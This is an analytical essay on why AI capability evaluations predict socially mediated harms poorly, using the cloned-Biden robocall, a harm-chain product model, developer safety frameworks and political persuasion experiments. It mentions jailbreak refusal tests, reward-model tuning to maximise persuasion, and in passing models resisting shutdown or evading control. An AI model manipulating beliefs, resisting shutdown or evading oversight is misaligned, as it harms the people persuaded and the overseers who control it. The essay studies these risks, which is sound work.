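# Why technical capability evaluations poorly predict socially mediated AI harms

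## What capability evaluations measure and what makes a harm socially mediated

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can produce. Testers give the model questions or tasks, then score the output or record whether the model completed the task. AI companies publish these scores when they release a model, and readers often take them as forecasts of the damage the model could do.

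Capability evaluations are a fairly direct guide to some kinds of damage. They are a much less direct guide to the damage done by propaganda, forged evidence, hoaxes and sexual deepfakes (synthetic sexual images of real people), which happens through people. Somebody has to encounter the content, and what follows depends on whether they believe it, how they feel about it, what their community makes of it, and what newsrooms, banks, courts or the police do next. A socially mediated harm is one that occurs only through what other people believe, feel or do in response to an output. "Other people" means anyone except the maker of the output, so it includes anyone the output depicts.

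### Capability evaluations, misuse evaluations and uplift studies

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, divides safety tests into those that examine only a model's outputs and those that examine how access to the model changes what people do. Capability evaluations examine only outputs. For example, the security company Irregular gives models hacking problems on real software and hardware and counts the successes. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy problems, compared with 14% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On the hard problems, the rate rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any in the top "Elite" class.

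A misuse evaluation assesses how much a model could help someone who intends harm. It tests the model's safeguards as well as its skill, since a capable model that reliably refuses is of little use to a criminal. OpenAI tested its models with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, that asked for forbidden help with hacking. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Other misuse evaluations rely on expert judges or on red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to produce harmful material. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that red-teaming exercises stop as soon as the harmful content appears, so they don't show whether a user could have done anything with it.

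An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. CSET's example is a 2024 study of planning a biological attack, by Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest at the research organisation RAND. The participants' expertise explained the quality of their plans better than access to a language model did. The comparison group keeps evaluators from crediting the model with what a person could have found using a search engine. Vaccaro and colleagues express the result as assisted performance divided by unassisted performance, so 1 means the AI made no difference.

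All of these tests use proxies, as CSET stresses, because nobody can ethically stage the real attack. For socially mediated harm, an uplift study might find that a propagandist with a model writes five times as many convincing posts in an afternoon. This measures the propagandist's output, but not how the posts affect readers.

### The harm chain, followed through one forged clip

The harm chain is the series of steps from a model's output through exposure, belief, action and institutional response to final damage. It extends the four stages that *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), a study of covert propaganda, uses to sort countermeasures: building the model, getting access to it, spreading the content and forming the belief. A well-documented forgery from the United States illustrates each step.

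The output was an audio clip in a cloned version of President Joe Biden's voice, telling Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's presidential primary in January 2024. Gizmodo quoted the clip: "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday." Steve Kramer, a political consultant working for a rival candidate, admitted commissioning the robocalls that played it. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Alleged coordinator of faked Biden robocall slapped with $6M fine* (2024) reports the allegation that Kramer hired a magician to make the recording. A capability evaluation of the voice-cloning tool would cover the making of the recording, and could measure how often listeners mistake the clone for Biden.

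Lingo Telecom transmitted the automated phone calls that carried the clip to thousands of voters two days before the vote. Delivering the calls did not require AI. The calls also showed a false caller number, which according to Fortune (2024) belonged to Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run a campaign for Biden. The number gave recipients evidence about who was calling before they heard the voice.

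A recipient might believe that Biden was speaking and still think the advice absurd. To be kept from voting, a Democrat also had to believe that a vote in the primary would be useless or wasted. Even a person who believed the message might not have acted differently, either because they had no plan to vote or because they voted out of habit.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, later fined Kramer $6 million for breaking a law on false caller numbers (*Forfeiture Order*, 2024). Lingo Telecom agreed to pay $1 million, WBUR (2024) reported. Both sanctions came months after the primary, so they could deter future callers but could not change who had voted. A warning from election officials before polling day acts earlier in the chain, while voters can still change their plans.

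The final damage would be the votes that people did not cast and any lasting doubt about genuine campaign calls, but the penalty measures neither. CyberScoop reports that the FCC set it at $1,000 for each of 3,000 falsely labelled calls, then doubled it because the conduct was egregious. The FCC counted exposure, which telephone records can show, and did not need to establish that any voter stayed home.

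Suppose 5,000 people receive a cloned-voice call meant to discourage voting. Half of them listen, a fifth of the listeners believe it, and a tenth of the believers stay at home when they would otherwise have voted. The loss is 5,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 50 votes. A better clone that doubled the rate of belief would raise the loss to 100 votes, but if it reached only 500 people, the loss would be 10. Testing the cloning tool can help estimate the rate of belief, but not how many people receive the call, how many listen, or how many believers stay at home.

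A product of four numbers simplifies real chains, because the steps affect one another. For example, a call from a familiar number may raise both the share of people who listen and the share who believe what they hear. Later steps can also affect earlier ones, as when a news report debunks a clip and plays it to people who had never heard it.

### Four cases at the edge of the definition

Malware, software that damages or takes over computers, falls mostly outside the definition of socially mediated harm because once it reaches a vulnerable machine it runs, whatever anyone believes. OpenAI accordingly defines its "Critical" level of cyber risk by what a model can do without human intervention, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. A test in which a model breaks into a realistic network comes close to sampling the harm itself. Defenders can limit the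 damage by patching systems and restoring backups, but malware can do damage without any human response, whereas a forged clip has no effect if nobody hears it. A good deal of malware does get in because somebody opened an attachment, and that stage is socially mediated because the person's mistaken belief is part of the attack.

Suppose next that a fraudster clones a customer's voice, calls the customer's bank and asks a clerk to move money. The harm depends on one person's belief, formed in a few minutes, and the loss follows at once. Public opinion and social norms play little part. The quality of the clone therefore matters a great deal, and a capability score should be more informative here than it was for the election call. But the bank can make the clone's quality nearly irrelevant by requiring clerks to hang up and call the number on file.

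A bomb hoax doesn't have to be believed to cause harm. A head teacher who receives an anonymous threat may be almost certain that it is false and still clear the school. If ignoring a real bomb would be 10,000 times as bad as evacuating, then evacuating is the better choice whenever the chance of a bomb exceeds 1 in 10,000. The disruption and fear follow from the evacuation procedure, which one plain sentence is enough to trigger. A model that writes more convincing threats therefore adds little to the harm of any single threat, although a model that sends thousands of them might add a lot.

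The last case is a sexual deepfake that is labelled as fake and that every viewer knows is fake. Nobody acquires a false belief, yet the person depicted may suffer humiliation, fear and harassment, and classmates or colleagues may treat them differently. The harm arises through people's feelings and what their community tolerates. A crude image can humiliate too, so realism is a poor guide to the injury. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) observe in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* that an image may be harder to "unsee" than a text is to "unread", and that synthetic speech in a particular person's voice can wrong that person in a way that a transcript would not reveal. Arguably, making the image wrongs the person depicted even if no one ever sees it. If so, that part of the wrong is not socially mediated and falls outside the definition.

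Harms are socially mediated to different degrees. A rough way to gauge the degree is to hold the output fixed, change the audience and the institutions around it, and see how much the damage changes. It changes little for malware already running on an undefended machine, but for the call to the bank, one office rule can reduce it from the whole sum to nothing.

Changing people's beliefs is also only one way to cause such harm. The hoax works through procedure, and the deepfake through feeling and social treatment. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* describes distraction, in which a propagandist floods a discussion with irrelevant or rival stories so that people overlook the damaging one. The quality of each message then matters much less, and an experiment that measured only changes in opinion would find no effect. The paper also warns that people who learn to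 expect manipulation may come to doubt credible sources too, even if no single message has persuaded them of anything.

### Three layers of evaluation, and a count from 2023

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023), from a group at Google DeepMind, sets out the best-known scheme for sorting evaluations by how much context they consider. It has three layers, each of which adds context to the one before. The capability layer covers the model and its technical parts, including its training data and outputs. The human interaction layer covers what happens to people who use a system or encounter its output. The systemic impact layer covers effects on the structures around the system, such as society, the economy and the natural environment.

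Their example is misinformation. At the capability layer, a tester asks how often a system produces factual errors. Only a study of people can show whether those errors mislead anyone, because that depends on who is using the system, for what, and whether the application clearly marks synthetic content. At the systemic layer, the question is whether public knowledge or trust in shared media suffers, which depends partly on the norms of information sharing and on whether a society has working fact-checkers. Some harms are visible only at this layer because their effect on each individual is too small to detect.

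The layers map loosely onto the harm chain. Output belongs to the capability layer, belief and individual action to human interaction, and institutional response to systemic impact. Exposure belongs to both human interaction and systemic impact, because each call reaches an individual voter but the number of voters called depends on networks and money. Weidinger and colleagues call the boundaries between layers gradual, and they do not rank the layers or require a particular order.

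They then collected the safety evaluations they knew of up to 10 October 2023 and sorted them into three categories. Weidinger and Isaac (2023) summarise the work in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* and give the shares as 85.6% capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact.

These figures describe the field three years ago, and they count evaluations without weighting them by effort or importance. A question set that a student assembled in a month counts as much as a year of fieldwork. The survey included only evaluations already applied to a generative AI system, which excluded most of what psychologists and political scientists know about rumour, propaganda and trust. The imbalance in AI testing was real, but researchers knew more about audiences than the 5.3% might suggest. Part of the imbalance reflects who does the testing. Weidinger and Isaac regard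 developers as best placed to test capabilities and outside parties to assess effects on society.

No later survey appears to have repeated the count on the same terms. Rauh and colleagues extended the collection to more than 200 evaluations, but only up to 15 December 2023. They found the same skew towards evaluating the model. Four evaluations covered audio output and none covered video, which leaves forged speech and footage almost untested. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes the repository behind these surveys as a "static resource".

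Related surveys reach similar conclusions, though their percentages do not form a trend with the 2023 figures. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) examined 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy, drawn from literature up to early 2024 and covering AI of every kind. Of these, 57.3% assess the model, 42.6% the output and 25.4% the interaction between user and output, with some measures in more than one group. The interaction share is higher than 9.1%, but 81 of the 201 interaction measures concern trust in AI systems, which is different from whether a voter believes a forged clip. The survey found no measures for political and civic harm or for technology-facilitated violence, the category that would naturally include sexual deepfakes. It also found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of a component to a harm that users experienced.

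*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources published after release. On a scale from 0 to 3 for detail, reporting on topics such as bias, privacy and environmental impact averaged 0.77 for developers and 2.64 for third parties. Part of this gap comes from the method, since outside studies were included because they had evaluated something, while developers scored zero where they reported nothing. The survey excluded effects on people and society, the ones most relevant to socially mediated harm, because they depend on how a model is deployed.

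The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (July 2026) still described a large share of evaluation research as focused on the model. Of 40 benchmarks for the safety of AI agents in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), 34 run in a sandbox, an artificial environment sealed off from the world. By contrast, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (October 2026) keeps the distinction between the three layers and compares models by their likely effects on users' physical, psychological and social wellbeing.

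*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68% rely on isolated single-turn exchanges and 79% rely mainly on pass or fail rates. These findings show that typical scores are far from measuring outcomes. The paper points out that halving a model's toxicity score need not halve anyone's exposure to harm, because nobody has checked the scale against real events. The review covered only benchmarks, so it cannot show how common studies of people have become.

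Yu and colleagues also show what it would take to connect a benchmark result to a harm, using the example of a company's legal liability when its model reproduces copyrighted text. The benchmark supplies a failure rate of 0.6%. They multiply it by the share of queries that try to provoke such a failure (about 1%), the share of infringements that lead to litigation (about 0.2%), the number of queries a medium-sized platform receives in a year (3.6 million) and the average damages (about $31,600). The result is roughly $10,000 a year, which they offer as an illustration and not a prediction. Four of the five factors came from outside the benchmark, and one of them, the rate of litigation, reflects an institutional response.

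## The argument that capability scores predict social harm poorly, premise by premise

The outside numbers that Yu and colleagues needed illustrate a general argument, that capability scores predict socially mediated harm poorly. It has four premises:

1. The harm passes through other people's reactions.
2. Those reactions, and the number of people exposed, vary more than the quality of the output does.
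3. Capability tests do not measure reactions or exposure.
4. Reactions and exposure do not rise and fall with capability.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If audiences and institutions always behaved the same way, a test could predict harm without measuring their behavior. If exposure rose in step with capability, a capability score would indicate exposure even without measuring it directly.

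The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a well-known version of this argument in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or file. The email might tell an employee that a deadline is near and that the details are attached. The text contains nothing malicious, and the model that writes it has no access to the harmful attachment, so a developer could block such emails only by preventing the model from writing emails at all. Email scanners, browsers and operating systems are better placed to catch the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people use it, and that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model.

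Their point is about safety, and it doesn't show that capability scores predict harm poorly. A ladder's safety depends on the ground under it, yet its load rating is useful because most ground is firm. The argument against scores also needs the premises that context varies a lot and that it varies independently of the score. The phishing example also applies less well when an agent writes the email, builds the fake login page and reads the replies. The agent then handles most of the operation, and a developer who monitors that account can see a pattern that no single email reveals.

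### Harm that begins with a reaction

The best objection to the first premise is that nearly every harm depends to some extent on how people react. The death toll from an engineered pathogen depends on how soon doctors identify it and whether people isolate themselves. If dependence on human reactions made capability scores poor predictors of harm, they would predict harm from biological weapons poorly too, and few evaluators accept that conclusion.

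A pathogen spreads further if people ignore it, so evaluators can learn something about the worst case by testing how much a model helps to make one. But a forged clip does nothing if everyone ignores it. Its worst case depends on the most credulous audience and the most careless institutions anyone can imagine, which a test of the clip doesn't measure.

Conversation complicates this answer because a chatbot, unlike a recorded voice, can respond to a listener's doubts. By adapting to each reply, it partly controls the reaction on which the harm depends. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks, accordingly defines dangerous manipulation by changes in belief and behaviour "over the course of interactions with the model". A score for conversational skill should therefore predict harm better for someone who talks to one chatbot for hours than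 for someone who scrolls past a post. Even then, a relative's advice or the bank's refusal to make the transfer may prevent the harm.

### Harm as a product of three factors

A simple model makes the other premises easier to test:

harm = effect per person × exposure × share of damage not averted

In the earlier example of the cloned-voice call, there were 2,500 listeners and the effect was 0.02 lost votes per listener. Nobody averted any of the damage, so the last factor was 1 and the loss was 2,500 × 0.02 × 1 = 50 votes. If election officials had reached half of those 50 people in time and persuaded them to vote, the last factor would have been 0.5 and the loss 25 votes.

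Logarithms turn the product into a sum: log harm = log effect + log exposure + log share not averted. Imagine an analyst who has records of several hundred incidents, each with its own value for the three factors. If the factors are independent, the variance of log harm is the sum of their variances. The covariance of log effect with log harm is simply the variance of log effect, because the other two terms do not move with it. Dividing that covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

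r = σ(effect) ÷ √(σ²(effect) + σ²(exposure) + σ²(share not averted))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of each factor. The "typical spread" expresses σ as a multiple, which is easier to read. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, a typical spread of 10 means that about two thirds of incidents lie between a tenth of the median and ten times the median.

In this example, the typical spreads are factors of 1.5 for effect per person, 10 for exposure and 3 for the share not averted. These are assumptions, not estimates from data, but 10 is not excessive for exposure, since one post can reach a dozen people and another millions. In base-10 logarithms, the standard deviations are 0.176, 1 and 0.477. The correlation is 0.176 ÷ √(0.031 + 1 + 0.228), or about 0.16. The table shows how it changes under other assumptions.

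| Illustrative case | Spread of effect per person | Spread of exposure | Spread of share not averted | Correlation of log effect with log harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All factors independent | 1.5 | 10 | 3 | 0.16 |
| Every incident reaches the same number of people | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 0.35 |
| Tools differ far more in effect | 10 | 10 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Tools differ enormously in effect | 100 | 10 | 3 | 0.87 |
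| Effect and exposure correlate at 0.5 | 1.5 | 10 | 3 | 0.56 |
| Effect correlates at 0.5 with exposure and at −0.5 with the share not averted | 1.5 | 10 | 3 | 0.38 |

A correlation of 0.16 means effect per person accounts for about 2.5% of the variation in log harm. For an analyst who knew nothing else about the tools, knowing the exact effect per person would reduce the typical spread in harm from 13.2 to 12.8. A real capability score would predict harm less well because it measures that effect imperfectly. If the score correlated at 0.7 with the true effect and had no other link to harm, its correlation with harm would be about 0.11.

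Greater capability can still increase harm. In the model, doubling the effect per person doubles the harm in every incident, whatever the correlation. The correlation describes how well a score separates large incidents from small ones, not how much damage better tools add overall. A defender of capability scores could therefore forecast yearly totals instead of single incidents, hoping that differences in exposure average out.

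They average out slowly because a few huge incidents dominate the total. With the illustrative spreads, and logarithms that follow a bell curve, an analyst would need nearly 80,000 incidents to estimate the average harm with a standard error of 10%. The formula also covers only incidents that do some harm, since zero has no logarithm. It therefore leaves out every clip that nobody played, although the difference between no harm and some harm may be the most important one to predict.

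### A large enough jump in capability

The spread of 1.5 is based on the assumption that the incidents involved tools of similar quality. Text generators from 2019 and 2026 differ much more than that, and a wider spread raises the correlation, to 0.67 for a spread of 10 and 0.87 for a spread of 100. So the premise that audiences vary more than outputs may hold among this year's models but fail across a decade of models.

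In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticises OpenAI for dropping persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The first version defined the "Critical" level for persuasion as a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. Mowshowitz argues that society could not cope with such a future model even if it knew and prepared in advance. Mowshowitz thinks even the "High" level below it, roughly the skill of a "country-wide change agent", is too dangerous for a company to leave society to handle.

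The product model partly supports this. In the cloned-voice example, 0.02 votes are lost per listener, and the most that could be lost is one vote per listener, so perfect persuasion would multiply the harm by 50. That factor is much larger than the typical spread of exposure in the illustrative case. A model that persuasive could presumably also persuade moderators, bank clerks and journalists, which would raise the share of damage not averted.

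The same ceiling limits the objection, though, because the effect per person can rise at most 50-fold here, while the audience for a message can range from ten people to ten million. A perfectly persuasive call that reached 50 people would result in as many lost votes as the ordinary call that reached 2,500. Fraud has a higher ceiling, because the loss from one conversation may range from £20 to a company's entire bank balance.

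If persuasive power jumped far enough, a capability score would predict a good deal about social harm, so the objection holds in that case. But it is no reason to think that the modest rise in score between one release and the next predicts anything similar.

### What the tests leave out, and capability as a necessary condition

Some tests now record people's reactions. A Google DeepMind representative said that the company's new manipulation evaluations include human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind (2026) describes measuring efficacy (how far people change) and propensity (how often a model uses manipulative techniques). Such tests could estimate effect per person much better than tests that only score outputs. But the researchers recruit the audience, and no platform or newsroom intervenes during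 the test, so these tests don't measure exposure or the share of damage not averted. In the illustrative case, a perfect measure of effect per person still yields a correlation of only 0.16. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing downstream impact and evaluating systems as separate areas of research.

A test can predict an outcome without measuring every factor the outcome depends on. Doctors use blood pressure to help forecast strokes, although it gives them little direct information about the state of the arteries in the brain. They can rely on it because researchers have followed patients for decades and recorded who had a stroke. Yu and colleagues pointed out that nobody has done the same for AI benchmarks. The predictive validity of the scores is therefore unknown, but the lack of such studies does not show that the scores predict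 harm poorly.

A more serious objection is that capability is a necessary condition for harm. A model that cannot clone a voice cannot produce a forged call from the president. A very low score on voice cloning therefore rules out harm by that route, and evaluators can say so without knowing anything about voters or telephone companies.

Developers build this reasoning into their policies. Google DeepMind sets "Critical Capability Levels" by tracing the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then identifying the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause it. It treats a model below every level as an acceptable risk because the model should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to such harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, describes the same asymmetry: some evaluations can help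 rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not establish that it has.

A capability that a harm requires is a good predictor of that harm only while models lack it. Widely available tools became good enough for voice cloning, passable propaganda and fake sexual images some time ago, so every such incident in the analyst's records involves a tool that met the minimum. That minimum is also low, since a one-sentence threat can empty a school and a crude image can humiliate the person it depicts. A low score therefore rules out very little for these harms. It rules out more for feats that remain difficult, such as persuading almost anyone to act against their own interests.

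### Whether exposure grows with capability

Capability includes more than the quality of a single output. A capable agent can raise exposure by opening accounts, choosing an audience and testing which version of a message spreads. It can also raise the share of damage not averted by rewriting posts until they pass a platform's filters. A better model may also attract more users, some of whom mean harm, and lower the cost of each message they send. These effects count against the premise that exposure and reactions are unrelated to capability.

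If log capability and log exposure correlate at ρ, the formula becomes:

r = (σ(effect) + ρσ(exposure)) ÷ √(σ²(effect) + σ²(exposure) + σ²(share not averted) + 2ρσ(effect)σ(exposure))

Capability here still means effect per person. With the illustrative spreads and ρ = 0.5, the numerator is 0.176 + 0.5 and the denominator is about 1.2, which gives a correlation of 0.56. The score then accounts for about 32% of the variation in log harm, against 2.5% when the factors are independent. About three quarters of the numerator comes from exposure, so the score predicts harm mainly because it correlates with how many people the content reaches.

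The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 4. Someone could accept that the harm is socially mediated, that exposure varies enormously and that no test measures it, and still expect capability scores to predict harm fairly well.

With these spreads, a correlation of 0.5 implies that a tool 1.5 times as effective typically has about three times the audience. That could happen if the best tools also ran the distribution, but it is less likely where distribution depends on things a model doesn't supply. Steve Kramer's forged call, for example, reached voters over Lingo Telecom's lines, and a better voice clone would not have added numbers to the call list. Attention is also limited, so if every campaign acquires an agent that posts ten times as often, people will not read ten times as much propaganda.

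Effect and exposure might even be negatively correlated, since crude jokes and images sometimes spread further than polished work. A correlation of about −0.18 between them would reduce the correlation with harm to zero. Companies with the most capable models may also monitor their users most closely, so that the share of damage not averted falls as capability rises. Adding a correlation of −0.5 between effect and that share reduces the correlation with harm from 0.56 to 0.38.

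Researchers need incident records, rather than reasoning about models, to determine which of these tendencies prevails. The records must link the tool used in each incident to how many people saw the result and what institutions did about it.

### The reply that thresholds exist for precaution

Developers can answer that they set capability thresholds to decide when to add safeguards, not to forecast harm. For that purpose, a model only has to reach the threshold before serious harm becomes possible. The threshold doesn't have to predict how much harm will follow, or where.

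The reply works well for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of training after determining that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking skill. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold, which requires stronger safeguards. Nobody had to estimate how many hospitals or banks an attacker would hit. OpenAI also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is a sensible precaution when a missed danger does far more harm than a false alarm, though it would be an odd way to make a forecast.

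The reply has two problems when applied to persuasion. First, a trigger is safe only if models below it cannot do serious damage. Suppose a company sets its threshold at five times the persuasive effect of current models. A current model whose output reaches ten times the usual audience would do twice as much harm as a model at the threshold with the usual audience, yet it would never set off the trigger. Second, under Google DeepMind's policy, a model must reach a capability level before the scope of its deployment and the history of related incidents count in deciding whether a misuse risk is acceptable. That order makes less sense if harm is limited mainly by exposure rather than capability. The policy does complement other Google safety policies, which address less severe risks.

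The other difficulty is that setting the threshold requires some kind of forecast. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold requires changes in belief and behaviour that would reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends on the size of the audience and how well institutions respond, so an evaluator cannot apply the definition with a capability score alone.

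A cautious evaluator could assume a large audience and weak institutions, then ask what effect per person would be dangerous. This is a legitimate use of capability tests and needs only a rough upper bound, but it produces a high rate of false alarms. In the illustrative case, an increase of one typical spread in both exposure and the share not averted multiplies the estimate by 30, and a test with that margin would flag many models that never cause serious harm.

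Mowshowitz uses the precautionary argument against OpenAI. He argues that a preparedness policy is meant to track risks long before they become problems, and that a company that waits until persuasion is dangerous enough to qualify may start too late. This is a good reason to keep measuring persuasion even if the scores predict harm poorly, provided that nobody takes a low score as reassurance about propaganda in general.

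### How developers and the EU treat persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a beta version from December 2023, limited the development and release of models according to their level of risk (summarised in the AGORA database of AI governance documents, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*). Persuasion was one of the risks OpenAI tracked. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), removed persuasion in April 2025 and kept three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Fortune reported the change under a headline saying that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

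OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Net new" means nobody could have caused the outcome at that scale or cost with the tools available before frontier AI. OpenAI says persuasion risks do not fit these criteria but does not say which ones they fail.

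Severity is an obvious possible reason for persuasion's absence from OpenAI's list, since lost votes and damaged trust are neither deaths nor financial losses. The requirement that a risk be measurable is more revealing. OpenAI asks for evaluations of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm", which is close to demanding predictive validity. If the four premises hold, persuasion fails this test. In that case, its absence from the list reflects the state of measurement as well as the size of the danger, and is not evidence that the danger is small.

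OpenAI also argues that many of the challenges of AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", which resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's position. It listed its support for C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for recording where media came from, and for state laws on the subject in Florida and California. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec (its rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

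These measures have the advantage of acting on parts of the harm chain that a capability test does not cover. Still, a risk that needs a societal solution can also be worth measuring in the model itself. In the second version of its framework, OpenAI created "Research Categories" for risks that do not yet meet the criteria, and committed to developing better threat models and tests for them. It put nuclear and radiological risks there, but left persuasion out of both this list and the list of risks that meet the criteria.

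OpenAI (2026) addressed manipulation again in a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 to explain how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The newer document covers four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. It also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework, counting an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

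OpenAI sets three capability tiers for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says it does not yet estimate the probability or severity of the harm, as it does for the other risks. The approach being exploratory cannot be the whole reason for the missing tiers, because most of the tiers for loss of control are exploratory too. OpenAI says that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than model evaluations before it. This view follows naturally from the premises about exposure, since monitoring can reveal actual campaigns and sometimes their reach. Relying on monitoring also means that the evidence arrives after the public has seen the content, and that a company sees only what happens on its own service.

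Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, and kept it in version 3.1 of April 2026. To reach the level, a model must be able to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts. Google DeepMind compares the resulting harm with a baseline without generative AI, so the threshold is for marginal risk, the harm that AI adds beyond what people could already do.

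On a plain reading, the reference to interactions with the model excludes much of what worries propaganda researchers. A voter who hears a forged recording or reads a hundred generated posts has not interacted with a model. OpenAI's definition covers campaigns that use such material but sets no threshold for them. Google DeepMind has a threshold, but it seems to miss many of these campaigns.

Google DeepMind also relies on society's response when it decides how carefully to guard such a model against theft. It argues against costlier security partly because manipulation does damage more slowly than other threats and partly because "social defenses" against large-scale misuse are viable. That may well be right, but it assumes something about the share of damage society would fail to avert, and the framework contains no measurement of that share. Version 3.1 added lower, earlier warning levels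 for CBRN threats and for models that might evade human control, but none for manipulation. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, objects that the policy still relies on the company's internal judgement with little external accountability. This objection is especially strong for a threshold that depends on expected harm.

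The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess four systemic risks, including harmful manipulation, and the Frontier Governance Framework publicly summarises how OpenAI does so. The Code's definition of harmful manipulation refers to its targets, either large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, as well as to techniques such as deception and personalised messages. The risk therefore depends partly on how many people are affected and what positions they hold, so a developer can hardly assess it from outputs alone.

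Practice is still unsettled. Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, so the framework's treatment of persuasion may change again. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside CBRN and cybersecurity as a dual-use capability, one with both benign and harmful uses. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the company's latest model, devotes about eleven pages to comparing the model with the manipulation threshold, roughly twice the length of the equivalent CBRN comparison. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and CBRN threats but none on manipulation.

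## How persuasive AI is, and which measurements of it mislead

Whether a model reaches a manipulation threshold depends first on how much it changes the people who talk to it. This is the effect per person in the product model, and several large experiments have measured it directly.

Nearly all measurements of AI persuasion use forced exposure, in which researchers pay or require participants to attend to a message. The persuasive effect is the difference in belief or behaviour afterwards between people who received the message and a control group, usually in percentage points. On a scale of agreement from 0 to 100, an effect of 10 points means that average agreement was 10 points higher than in the control group. That could happen because one person in ten moved from one end of the scale to the other, or because everyone moved 10 points.

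### Nineteen models and 707 political issues

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers had 76,977 UK adults each talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model tried to move participants towards a position the researchers had chosen in advance, and participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue before and after the conversation. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

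Conversation persuaded people more than reading did. A 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted readers' views by 6.1 points, while a conversation with the same model shifted people's views by about 9. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computation used for a model's initial training, which was the measure of size, went with about 1.6 more points. The relation was clear among open models that the researchers had all adapted for conversation in the same way. Among models that companies had finished training by their own methods, it was too weak to distinguish from zero.

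Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from its main stock of text, mattered more for those commercial models. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably equal in size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points the researchers estimated for a hundredfold increase in computation.

The researchers also did their own post-training, in which they trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how far each possible reply would change a participant's mind. At every turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to the two open models' average effect of 7.3 points. An earlier version of the paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), reports that the smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a version of GPT-4o that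 was far larger and more expensive. The same technique added only 0.6 points on average to the effect of commercial models.

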